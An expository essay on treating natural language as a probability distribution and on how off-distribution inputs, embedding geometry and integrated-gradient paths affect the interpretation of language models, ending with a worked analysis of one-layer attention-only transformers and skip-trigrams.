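# Natural language as a probability distribution, and what off-distribution inputs do to the analysis of language models

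## Language as a set of sentences and as a probability distribution

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable every possible continuation is. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its weights until its predictions fit that writing well. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network carries out, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. They delete words from an input to see which ones mattered, read information out of the network's internal states, or overwrite those states to see how the output changes. Many of these methods put the network into a condition that ordinary text seldom or never produces, which the literature mostly calls the out-of-distribution problem. The resulting findings may describe how the network treats strange inputs and reveal little about how it treats normal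 ones.

Whether an input counts as strange depends on what normal text is, and there are two old ways to define it. A linguist may treat English as a set of sentences, so that a string of words either belongs to it or does not, while a statistician may treat it as a probability distribution, in which some strings are common and others almost never occur. Language models follow the statistical approach, and intuitions from the set view often mislead people about what a model has learned.

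Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For example, the tokenisers examined in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) keep "Question" whole but split "Passage" in two. The model represents each input token by an embedding, a vector of numbers. Its layers then compute further vectors, called activations, from the embeddings. People sometimes picture natural embeddings or activations as lying near a manifold, a smooth surface of lower dimension than the space around it. An attribution is a score for how much each input token contributed to an output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to observe its effect.

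### Two definitions

*Syntactic Structures* (Chomsky, 1957) gives the classic definition of a language as a set of sentences. The set may be finite or infinite, but each sentence has finite length and is built from a finite set of elements. If $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite strings over a vocabulary, a language $L$ is a subset of $\Sigma^*$, and a grammar is a device that generates every string in $L$ and no others. Each string is therefore either in the language or not. Chomsky knew that speakers are unsure about many strings, and proposed building the simplest grammar that gets the clear cases right, then using that grammar to classify the rest.

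A set contains no information about frequency. Suppes (1970), in *Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Languages*, complained that a purely formal grammar makes no distinction between a sentence of ordinary length and one of more than $10^{50}$ words, although the distribution of lengths is among the most obvious facts about real speech. A probability distribution does record such facts. It gives each string $x$ a number $p(x)$ of zero or more, and the numbers add up to one. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole string factors into a product of next-token probabilities:

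$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This is how a language model represents a distribution over texts. At each position it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_i=v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The end of the text counts as a token too, so finite strings get probabilities of their own.

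The support of a language model's distribution, meaning all the strings with a probability above zero, includes every finite string, even twenty copies of a semicolon, so it can't be used to pick out a set of sentences. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every position, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, regard this as a virtue, since a usable system has to cope with ungrammatical input. People do cut off the distribution when they generate text. In top-p sampling, for example, the program keeps the most probable tokens up to some total probability, such as 90%, and discards the others. This creates a hard boundary, but the sampling program imposes it, and it moves whenever someone changes the setting.

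### The typical set

Information theory offers a more useful notion, the typical set. The entropy of a source is its average surprise per token in bits, where a token with probability $p$ given the preceding text has surprise $-\log_2 p$. An entropy of 3 bits means that the next token is, on average, as hard to guess as a fair choice among eight options. Shannon showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that, for a source whose statistics stabilize over a long text, nearly all the probability falls on sequences whose average surprise per token is close to the entropy. These sequences form the typical set. If the entropy is $H$ bits per token, the set contains about $2^{nH}$ sequences of length $n$, each with a probability of about $2^{-nH}$.

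With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}\approx 2^{312}\approx 10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. If we assume, for illustration, an entropy of 3 bits per token, about $2^{60}\approx 10^{18}$ of them are typical. That is one string in $2^{252}$, so someone who drew 20-token strings uniformly at random would in practice never draw a typical one. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem is about long sequences, and at 20 tokens the surprise per token still varies a lot from one natural string to the next. But no reasonable correction would close so large a gap.

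The most probable sequence can be quite unlike the sequences a distribution typically produces. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 0.000027. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. Sequences with between 5 and 15 tails have a total probability of about 94%. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of 0.15 bits per toss, well below the coin's entropy of 0.47 bits per toss.

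A string can be odd because it is too predictable, as well as because it is too surprising. A page that repeats one phrase becomes very easy to predict after the first few lines, so its probability per token is high, but hardly any natural page looks like it.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) to the degree that it is improbable under a stated reference distribution, usually the training data. But every particular 20-token sentence is improbable, since even a typical one has a probability near $2^{-60}$. The total probability of a class of inputs is more informative, such as all texts that repeat one phrase for a page or all sentences with every third word missing. How OOD an input is therefore depends partly on the class we choose to put it in, and no theorem determines that choice.

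### Why a cut-off on probability fails

If the support is too large, it might work better to define English as the set of strings with probability above some threshold $t$. Chomsky attributed a version of this idea to the linguist Charles Hockett. In Hockett's account, linguists simplify by treating very low probabilities as impossible. However, a string can fall below $t$ for several unrelated reasons.

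One of them is length. Probabilities sum to one, so at most $1/t$ strings can have a probability of $t$ or more. If English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, all but finitely many fall below any positive threshold. The effect is large even at everyday lengths. At 3 bits per token, an ordinary sentence of 20 tokens has a probability near $2^{-60}$, and one of 40 tokens near $2^{-120}$. Five tokens of garble at 10 bits each have a probability near $2^{-50}$, about a thousand times that of the 20-token sentence.

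A string can also be rare because people seldom have a reason to produce it. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, lists this among Chomsky's objections, with the example that New York comes up in text more often than Dayton, Ohio, for no linguistic reason. Hu and colleagues contrast "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The first is grammatical but contains an uncommon name, while the second contains an error but has a common subject, so a well-calibrated model could reasonably give the second a higher probability. They found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns less probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", because the fact that Earth has one moon outweighs the agreement error.

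Some grammatical errors are also common. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", where the plural noun next to the verb leads people to make the verb plural. They judge that this sentence almost certainly occurs more often than a grammatical one about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole. A model that fits real text well should therefore give the error a higher probability. Dividing by length would fix the first problem, but a common error could still score higher than a rare grammatical sentence.

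### The argument over grammar and probability

Shannon treated English as a statistical source, which did not require him to separate sentences from non-sentences. He built a series of approximations to English by drawing symbols first with equal probability, then according to their frequencies, and then according to the symbols before them. The output looked more like English at each step. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he estimated the redundancy of English, the amount its statistical structure constrains a text, at roughly 75%.

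Chomsky's reply turned on two strings:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse, so a statistical model would rule both out on the same grounds. Yet speakers read the first with normal sentence intonation and the second as a list of unrelated words, and they find the first easier to remember. He concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "statistically close to English". He also argued that if all sequences of a given length were ranked by their statistical closeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. In a footnote, however, he allowed that probabilistic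 models of the *use* of language, built once the grammar is in hand, could be quite rewarding.

The weak step is the one from "never occurred" to "ruled out on identical grounds". Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that it holds only if a model estimates each probability by the relative frequency in the sample, so that anything unseen gets zero. Statisticians already had methods for reserving some probability for unseen events, and one of them, by Turing and Good, had appeared in 1953. Pereira then tried the two strings on a small model of word pairs. Instead of storing a separate probability for every pair, the model passes through a hidden class $c$:

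$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

where $x$ is one word, $y$ is the next, and there are only 16 classes. A pair that never occurred still gets a sensible probability if words like $x$ tend to precede words like $y$. Trained on newspaper text, the model made the grammatical string about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal.

Pereira's result refutes the original example, but not everything Chomsky said. It shows that a statistical model can correctly rank one pair of strings made of the same five words. It does not test Chomsky's claim about the ranked list, which later measurements largely support.

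Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, came at the question from human judgements. Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to a speaker, and they found that people's ratings come in degrees. A yes-or-no grammar cannot directly produce graded ratings, but neither can acceptability simply be probability, for the reasons about length and rare words above. One of the scores they studied corrects for both:

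$$\mathrm{SLOR}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\log p(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i)\Big)$$

The second term subtracts the log-frequency of each word on its own, and the division removes the effect of length. Looking back on that work in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau described models trained on plain text as predicting human ratings with "encouraging" accuracy. They were replying to *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018), which had questioned, among other things, whether a theory of grammar should be judged by graded ratings. The question is reasonable, because ratings could be graded even if the grammar were not. Tiredness, memory load and a silly meaning can all lower a sentence's score.

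Hu and colleagues assume that a writer starts with a message $m$ and makes an error with small probability $r$ when putting it into words. A grammatical string then has a log-probability of about $\log p(m)$. An ungrammatical string one error away from it has about $\log p(m)+\log r+c$, where $c$, which they treat as constant, depends on how many different errors were possible and on what the neighbouring strings mean. Subtracting the second log-probability from the first cancels the message term and leaves $-\log r-c$. This is why researchers compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and otherwise mean the same. For two unrelated sentences, the message terms do not cancel, and the difference between them can outweigh the effect of the error.

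Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on English minimal pairs, and the grammatical sentence got the higher probability about 80% of the time. They then pooled the sentences and measured how often a random grammatical one outscored a random ungrammatical one. None of the five scores they tried, including SLOR, got above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Critics such as Evelina Leivada and her co-authors take the lack of a threshold between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as evidence against the models, since people can judge a sentence on its own. Hu and colleagues reply that models that have learned the distribution of real text should have no such threshold, so the measure is at fault. The data fit this explanation rather well, but it leaves open whether the models represent grammaticality separately from probability.

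Two groups looked for a grammaticality signal in model activations. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens. On sentences labelled by linguists, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones better than string probability did, but it was worse at separating plausible from implausible meanings. The English-trained probe also worked on other languages. On Swedish, with Google's Gemma-2-9B, its separation was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for string probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, string probability beat the probe in all four models tested. This is roughly what one would expect if both sentences in a pair convey the same message, so that the message's probability cancels when the two are compared. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural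 Language Models*, tested 25 models with a simpler probe, the line from the average activation for ungrammatical sentences to the average for grammatical ones. They also found a separation that string probability and other sentence properties could not fully explain.

Wang and colleagues quote the linguist Roni Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. That claim now looks too strong, although a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to predict the next token. For interpreting networks, the more important lesson is that the boundary of grammar is not the boundary of the training distribution. Deleting a word from a sentence may leave something ungrammatical but common, or something grammatical but very rare, and only the probabilities bear directly on how much training shaped the model's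 response.

### What training leaves open

The connection between probability and training is short enough to derive. Let $x$ be a context together with the token that follows it, and let $\ell_f(x)$ be the loss of model $f$ there: the number of bits of surprise at the token that actually came next. Training minimises the average

$$L(f)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell_f(x)$$

in which each case counts in proportion to its probability. Now take two models $f$ and $g$ that make identical predictions everywhere except on a set of contexts $A$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability of $A$. Everything outside $A$ cancels. If the loss always lies between 0 and some largest value $B$, then

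$$|L(f)-L(g)|=\Big|\sum_{x\in A}p(x)\,\big(\ell_f(x)-\ell_g(x)\big)\Big|\le\varepsilon B$$

The surprise has no upper limit unless token probabilities have a minimum, because a model can give the true next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. If neither model ever gives a token a probability below $2^{-40}$, then $B$ is 40 bits. With $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$, the two losses differ by at most $4\times10^{-8}$ bits per token, out of a total of perhaps 3, which is too small a difference to detect in a training run. One model might respond sensibly to the contexts in $A$ and the other with nonsense, and no one could tell from the loss which model was which.

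The bound shows that the training objective hardly distinguishes $f$ from $g$, but it does not imply that training is equally likely to produce either. A network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so whatever it learns from common text carries over in some form to rare text, and a change that altered its behaviour only on $A$ might be hard to make. For example, Pereira's 16-class model made good predictions about word pairs it had never seen, because they shared parameters with pairs it had seen. What a network does on improbable input depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, as well as on the data. Sometimes it generalises excellently, but this has to be checked separately because a low training loss does not establish it.

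Text can be in distribution without having appeared in the training data. Hu and colleagues give the size of Llama-3-70B's training data as 15 trillion tokens, so the data contain at most about $1.5\times10^{13}$ different stretches of 20 tokens. On the illustrative figures above, there are about $10^{18}$ typical stretches of that length. Even if every stretch in the data were typical and different from the rest, the data would include at most about one in 70,000 of the typical ones. Nearly everything the model handles well is therefore new to it. An unseen typical sentence differs from an unseen scrambled one because the training data contain a vast number of sentences like the typical one and few like the scrambled one, so errors on typical sentences would have greatly increased the training loss.

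### Which distribution counts

All of this assumes a distribution $p$, and a modern model has several candidates. Developers first train the model on a broad collection of text, mostly from the internet (pretraining). They then usually train it further on smaller, more selective data, such as requests paired with good answers (fine-tuning). Users then write their own prompts, which may not resemble either dataset. A request formatted as a chat turn is unusual in pretraining text but normal in a chat assistant's fine-tuning data, while the reverse is true of a paragraph from the middle of a novel with no request attached.

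The derivation shows that the $p$ in the loss bound is the distribution that the developers were averaging over at that stage of training. During fine-tuning, this is the distribution of the fine-tuning data, so behaviour on ordinary prose may drift without much effect on the fine-tuning loss, though the weights start from their pretrained values. The prompts the system receives in use do not enter the bound unless the developers collect them and train on them, but they still matter because whether an explanation holds in practice depends on those inputs.

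Researchers often handle this by narrowing the question. Wang and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models because that kind of fine-tuning changes the next-token distribution in task-specific ways, which would have confounded their comparison. Hu and colleagues also used models without fine-tuning, but they needed the frequency of each token in training data they could not see. They estimated it by counting tokens in a million documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. This is probably close enough for common tokens, but the frequencies of rare tokens are harder to estimate and matter most. Shannon noticed the same difficulty in 1951, when his estimates became more erratic and more dependent on the type of text as he took longer stretches of structure into account.

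A language model's own probabilities are an unreliable measure of how improbable a string is where the training data are sparse, because the training loss did little to make them accurate there. This limits their usefulness, even though they are easy to obtain and cover every string.

A small case from Shilpika and colleagues shows how unreliable such inferences are. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a short text about the Cassini space probe, headed "Passage", followed by a question about the probe's launch date, and got a muddled answer. When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer became coherent. They concluded that the layout with "Passage" and "Question" had apparently been unusual in the training data. That may be true, but the heading's rarity alone cannot explain the muddled answer, because they got the same coherent answer when they changed only the second half of the word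 to give "Passentence", which is surely rarer than "Passage" in any body of text. Their experiments also included the OLMo models, whose developer publishes the training text, so anyone could count how often each layout occurs in it.

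## Do token embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

Normal inputs can be described by their probability, but researchers who work on images often describe them geometrically, using the manifold hypothesis. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, one for each pixel, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. The hypothesis is that natural images lie near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions. A handwritten 3 can slant, thicken or shrink and still look like a 3, but few other kinds of change would leave it recognizable. An image's tangent space is the set of directions in which it can change slightly while staying near the surface.

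Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used this picture to judge attributions for image classifiers. The attributions they studied come from the gradient, which records how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Such an attribution $E$ has one number per pixel, so it is a direction in the same space as the images. They measured how much of it lies in the tangent space $\mathcal{T}_x$ at the image $x$:

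$$\frac{\|\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{T}_x}E\|}{\|E\|}$$

The score is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. A random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the surface and $d$ is the number of pixels. To get a dataset whose surface they knew exactly, they trained a network to generate images of digits from ten numbers and used those images. With $k=10$ and $d=1{,}024$, a random direction scores about 0.1. On all six of their datasets, the raw gradient scored higher than a random direction, and three refinements of it, including integrated gradients, scored higher still.

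Participants in a user study also found the tangent part of digit attributions more structured than the perpendicular part. This supports using the measure to predict what looks sensible to people, but it does not establish faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the classifier computes. Bordt and colleagues observed that under ordinary training, the gradient drifted away from the tangent space as the classifier fitted its labels more closely. A messy attribution may therefore accurately describe a network that responds to unnatural changes.

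### What changes for text

A token cannot be changed slightly in the way that a pixel can be made a little brighter. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and represents each by an embedding of 768 numbers, so only 50,257 points in the 768-dimensional space correspond to tokens. The model also adds a vector for the position in the text, which moves the points but does not fill the gaps between them. The straight line from the embedding of "cat" to that of "dog" contains infinitely many vectors, and in general only its two endpoints are token embeddings.

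A smooth surface can pass through any finite set of points if it may bend sharply enough, so the hypothesis is testable for tokens only with a limit on the bending. Mathematicians set this limit by requiring a minimum reach. A surface's reach is the largest distance within which every point has a single closest point on the surface. The reach of a circle is its radius, and a surface with a very tight fold has a reach near zero. The embedding table lists each token once, however often people use it, so you cannot tell from its shape which sequences of tokens are typical.

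### Counting neighbours

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the surroundings of every token in four open models. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to refute, is that the embeddings around a token come from a flat, smooth surface. For each token they counted the number $N(r)$ of tokens whose embeddings lie within a distance $r$. On a $k$-dimensional surface the volume within that distance grows as $r^k$, so

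$$\log N(r)\approx k\log r+c$$

Doubling the radius doubles the count along a line and quadruples it on a plane. The slope of the logarithmic plot therefore estimates the local dimension, and on a manifold it should stay constant as long as $r$ is below the reach. Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the hypothesis were true.

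They also tested a looser assumption, that the embeddings form a fibre bundle, which allows the dimension to be lower at long range than at short range. A long, narrow strip of paper covered with dots is an example. The number of dots inside a circle grows as $r^2$ while the circle fits within the strip, but only as $r$ once the circle is much wider than the strip. Under this assumption, the slope can fall as the radius increases but cannot rise, so a significant rise is evidence against the fibre bundle as well as the manifold.

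| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues' tests rejected the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in 740 to 970, depending on the model, though they call the rejections frequent in their published abstract. Even so, one genuine irregularity is enough to show that the whole set of embeddings is not a gently curved surface. The number of tests is a bigger worry, because at a threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in 50,257 uncorrected tests, not far below the 68 found in GPT-2. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, so the result depends heavily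 on that correction.

GPT-2's smallest p-value is about $3\times10^{-8}$. Multiplying it by the number of tokens, a standard cautious correction for testing many tokens, gives 0.0015. The same calculation gives less than 0.01 for each of the other models. If the test is well calibrated, each model very probably has some irregular tokens, but the list of which tokens are irregular is less reliable.

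The dimension estimates are also evidence against a smooth surface. At small radii the estimate is 20 or less for a quarter of GPT-2's tokens and 531 or more for another quarter, whereas a single smooth surface has the same dimension everywhere. Estimates in the hundreds are unreliable when they rest on only 50,000 points, but noise would have to be severe to produce that spread. Robinson and colleagues also had to estimate the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the embeddings may still lie on a smooth surface that curves so sharply that straight-line approximations fail over short distances.

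A token that passes the test may still be irregular. For example, if dots are spread evenly along two crossing lines, the number within a distance $r$ of the crossing is proportional to $r$, so the slope is a constant 1 and the crossing passes the test. Yet the cross is not a manifold there, because no neighbourhood of the crossing, however small, looks like a piece of a single line. A constant slope is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth surface, and noise can hide a real change of slope when a token has few neighbours. The 99.9% of tokens without a rejection therefore can't be counted as evidence for smoothness.

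Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregularities may come from words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "wins" and "monitor". Their lists also contain "Disney" and "Isaiah", which fit that explanation less well. Llemma7B and Mistral7B share a vocabulary but have different irregular tokens, and Robinson and colleagues attribute this difference to training. Chance rejections would also differ between models, so the evidence would be stronger if the same tokens stood out in repeated training runs.

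### Do irregular tokens make responses unstable?

The claim with the most practical weight concerns two prompts that mean the same. If one of them contains an irregular token, Robinson and colleagues argue, the response to it will likely be less stable. They support this with a theorem. Let $w$ be the length of the context window (the number of tokens the model can take in), $\ell$ the number of coordinates in an embedding, $d$ the dimension of a smooth surface large enough to contain the tokens, and $m$ the number of output tokens someone collects. If

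$$\frac{2wd}{\ell}<m\le w$$

then transformers, the type of network used in all four models, will generally carry the set of input sequences into the output without tearing it or merging its points. Irregular points in the input remain irregular in the output. Mistral7B, with $d=48$ and $w=\ell=4{,}096$, meets the condition from 97 output tokens upwards. GPT-2 would need 1,038, slightly more than its window of 1,024, unless one uses the much lower dimension estimated at larger radii.

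However, a function can preserve an irregularity without amplifying small changes. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged preserves every sharp point, but responds to a small change with an equally small one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a model is stable, because stability depends on the size of the response. Robinson and colleagues did not test model responses experimentally and leave that to future work. On their conference poster, they write more cautiously that irregular tokens "may result in instabilities". A fair experiment would compare paraphrases whose tokens are equally common in the training data, since a model might handle a rare token badly just because it had few training examples of it.

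### A path through vectors that are not tokens

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), crosses the gaps between tokens by design. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, such as a black image or a row of padding tokens, which developers use to fill empty positions. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and averages the gradient on the way. The score of coordinate $i$ is

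$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output to explain and $\alpha$ marks the position along the line. The scores of all coordinates add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. For text, adding the scores within one embedding gives a score for the token.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with the embeddings $(0,0)$ for padding, $(1,0)$ for "not" and $(0,1)$ for "good". The input is "not good" and the baseline is two padding tokens. Halfway along the path, the model receives $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, and neither is an embedding of any token. The same holds at every point strictly between the ends. Now let $u$ be the first number of the first vector and $v$ the second number of the second vector, and take two models:

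$$F=uv,\qquad G=u^3v$$

On real tokens, $u$ and $v$ are each 0 or 1, so both models output 1 for "not good" and 0 for the other eight two-token inputs. On the path, $u=v=\alpha$. For $F$, integrated gradients gives each word $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=1/2$. For $G$, it gives "not" $\int_0^1 3\alpha^3\,d\alpha=3/4$ and "good" $\int_0^1\alpha^3\,d\alpha=1/4$.

The models give the same output on every possible text, so their explanations differ only because of how the models process vectors that no text produces. A real network may interpolate sensibly between embeddings, but researchers have to check this separately, as they do with rare text.

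Even a gradient taken exactly at a real input has this problem, because a derivative depends on the function's values right around the embedding. At "not good", the derivatives with respect to $u$ and $v$ are 1 and 1 for $F$, but 3 and 1 for $G$.

### Following inputs with equal outputs

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, build a method on such derivatives. They treat the input space as a manifold and the network as a smooth function on it. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. If the input changes by a small $\delta$, the squared distance between the old and new outputs is about $\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\delta$. They call $J^{\top}J$ the pullback metric because it measures the distance between nearby inputs by the distance between their outputs.

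Moving the input along an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue zero leaves the output unchanged, to a first approximation. Their algorithm takes a short step in such a direction, recomputes the matrix and repeats, tracing a curve of inputs with nearly equal outputs. A second algorithm follows the other eigenvectors to reach inputs that produce different outputs. They also use each token's largest eigenvalue to score its influence on the output. When BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, predicted "ham" in a sentence about food, "pizza" and "cheese" were the most influential tokens. In the example above, this score would be 1 for both words under $F$, but 9 for "not" and 1 for "good" under $G$.

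If a model has two output scores and one 768-number embedding is free to vary, at least 766 independent directions leave the output unchanged to first order. A curve traced along these directions will therefore almost never pass through a token's embedding. Benfenati and colleagues have to convert points on the curve back into tokens to make them readable, and the resulting text may not give the same output as the original vector.

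The test results do not contradict the assumption that Benfenati and colleagues make. They assume an open, connected space on which the network is smooth, and the full embedding space qualifies even though the tokens do not. Robinson and colleagues accept that the full space is a manifold "as it is Euclidean", meaning that it is ordinary flat space. Their rejections concern only the scattered points that tokens occupy within it. Bordt and colleagues assume that natural images lie on a thin surface inside pixel space and make no claim about text, so the results do not contradict them either. Drawing conclusions about texts from a smooth path through embedding space is still doubtful, because there are gaps between tokens, and it would be doubtful even if every token had passed the neighbour test.

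### Keeping the path near real tokens

Sanyal and Ren, in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. At each step, their method picks a nearby word as an anchor, then adjusts the anchor's coordinates so that each one only increases or only decreases between the word and the baseline. The method needs this to approximate the integral by a sum, but the adjustment leaves the points near word embeddings instead of exactly on them. On several sentiment datasets, their explanations did better than those from ordinary integrated gradients in both automatic and human evaluations. But all the words still move at once, so an intermediate input may resemble a string of words that nobody would write.

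Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) changes one word at a time and holds the others fixed. It also uses a mask token as the baseline, because models such as BERT meet that token constantly in pretraining. Enguehard reported improvements over ordinary integrated gradients on several models and datasets. If $x^{(i)}$ is the input with word $i$ masked, and $j$ runs over the coordinates of that word's embedding, the scores satisfy

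$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)=F(x)-F\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

Apart from a final rescaling, the word's score is the change in output from masking it. The vectors along the path cancel out, so the disagreement in the toy example disappears. With padding as the baseline, both words score 1 under both models.

The masked sentence is still a problem, because a classifier fine-tuned on complete sentences may never have been trained on masked ones. The automatic evaluations in both papers also mask or delete high-scoring words and measure how much the output changes. This test favors a score that equals the effect of masking, so the reported gains are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look.

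## Reading a one-layer transformer with and without its training text

Deleting a word or following a path between embeddings can give the model input unlike its training text. Reading the weights directly seems to avoid this problem. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, so a researcher might hope to read them like source code and get a description that always holds. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried this on the smallest transformers they could build. Their claim to have succeeded started an argument about whether weights mean anything without the data.

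### Attention and skip-trigrams

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, which starts as the token's embedding. Attention heads move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a score for every token so far, turns the scores into proportions with softmax, and adds information from those tokens to the current vector in those proportions. A final matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Large models alternate attention with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers and used at most two layers of attention.

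With a single layer, the matrices multiply out into tables whose rows and columns are tokens. Let $b$ be the current token, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ the tokens so far (including $b$ itself) and $c$ a candidate for the next token. Ignoring position, the score of $c$ is

$$z_c=\beta(b,c)+\sum_h\sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\,\omega_h(a_j,c),\qquad \alpha_{h,j}=\frac{e^{\sigma_h(a_j,b)}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma_h(a_k,b)}}$$

The table $\beta$ records which tokens tend to follow $b$. For each head $h$, $\sigma_h$ gives the attention score between two tokens, and $\omega_h$ gives how much attending to a token raises or lowers each candidate. Anyone can compute these tables from the weights without running the model, although with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens each table has 2.5 billion entries.

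If $\sigma_h(a,b)$ and $\omega_h(a,c)$ are both large, an earlier $a$ and a current $b$ together make $c$ more likely. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", for instance, "keep" occurs somewhere earlier, "in" is the current token and "mind" is the prediction. They claimed that a one-layer attention-only transformer amounts to a table of word pairs plus several collections of skip-trigrams, which researchers can "simply read off" the matrices. They compared understanding the model this way to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood but has far too many numbers to keep in mind.

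The tables also explain some mistakes that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone, which is a point in favour of reading weights. No entry depends on all three tokens at once, so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such "bugs" in their models.

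### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot predict

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the claim is false if taken as mathematics. His counterexample is a language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, which we can assume are equally common. The model sees three letters and has to predict the fourth.

The current token is always Q, so the table of pairs is no help. A precedes T in one string and F in another, and the same is true of B, C and D. Knowing any one earlier letter therefore leaves the answer at 50%. Adding up the evidence from two letters doesn't help either. Suppose each letter contributes a fixed amount $t$ to the lead of T over F, and Q contributes $k$. The four strings require

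$$t_A+t_C+k>0,\quad t_B+t_D+k>0,\quad t_A+t_D+k<0,\quad t_B+t_C+k<0$$

The two positive expressions and the two negative expressions have the same sum, $t_A+t_B+t_C+t_D+2k$, which would have to be both above and below zero.

A one-layer transformer can still solve the task, because a head's attention proportions add up to one. If a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others. Shlegeris used two heads, with these scores and effects when the current token is Q:

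| Token | Head 1: attention score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: attention score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | none | 100,000 | none |
| B | 100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | −100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |

On ACQ, head 1 puts practically all its attention on C and raises T, while head 2 puts all its attention on A and adds nothing. On BCQ, head 1 attends to B and adds nothing, while head 2 attends to C and raises F. The other two strings work the same way with D. The scores are huge only for clarity, since a gap of 20 would leave just a few billionths of the attention for other tokens. Shlegeris thought ordinary training would probably find such a solution easily.

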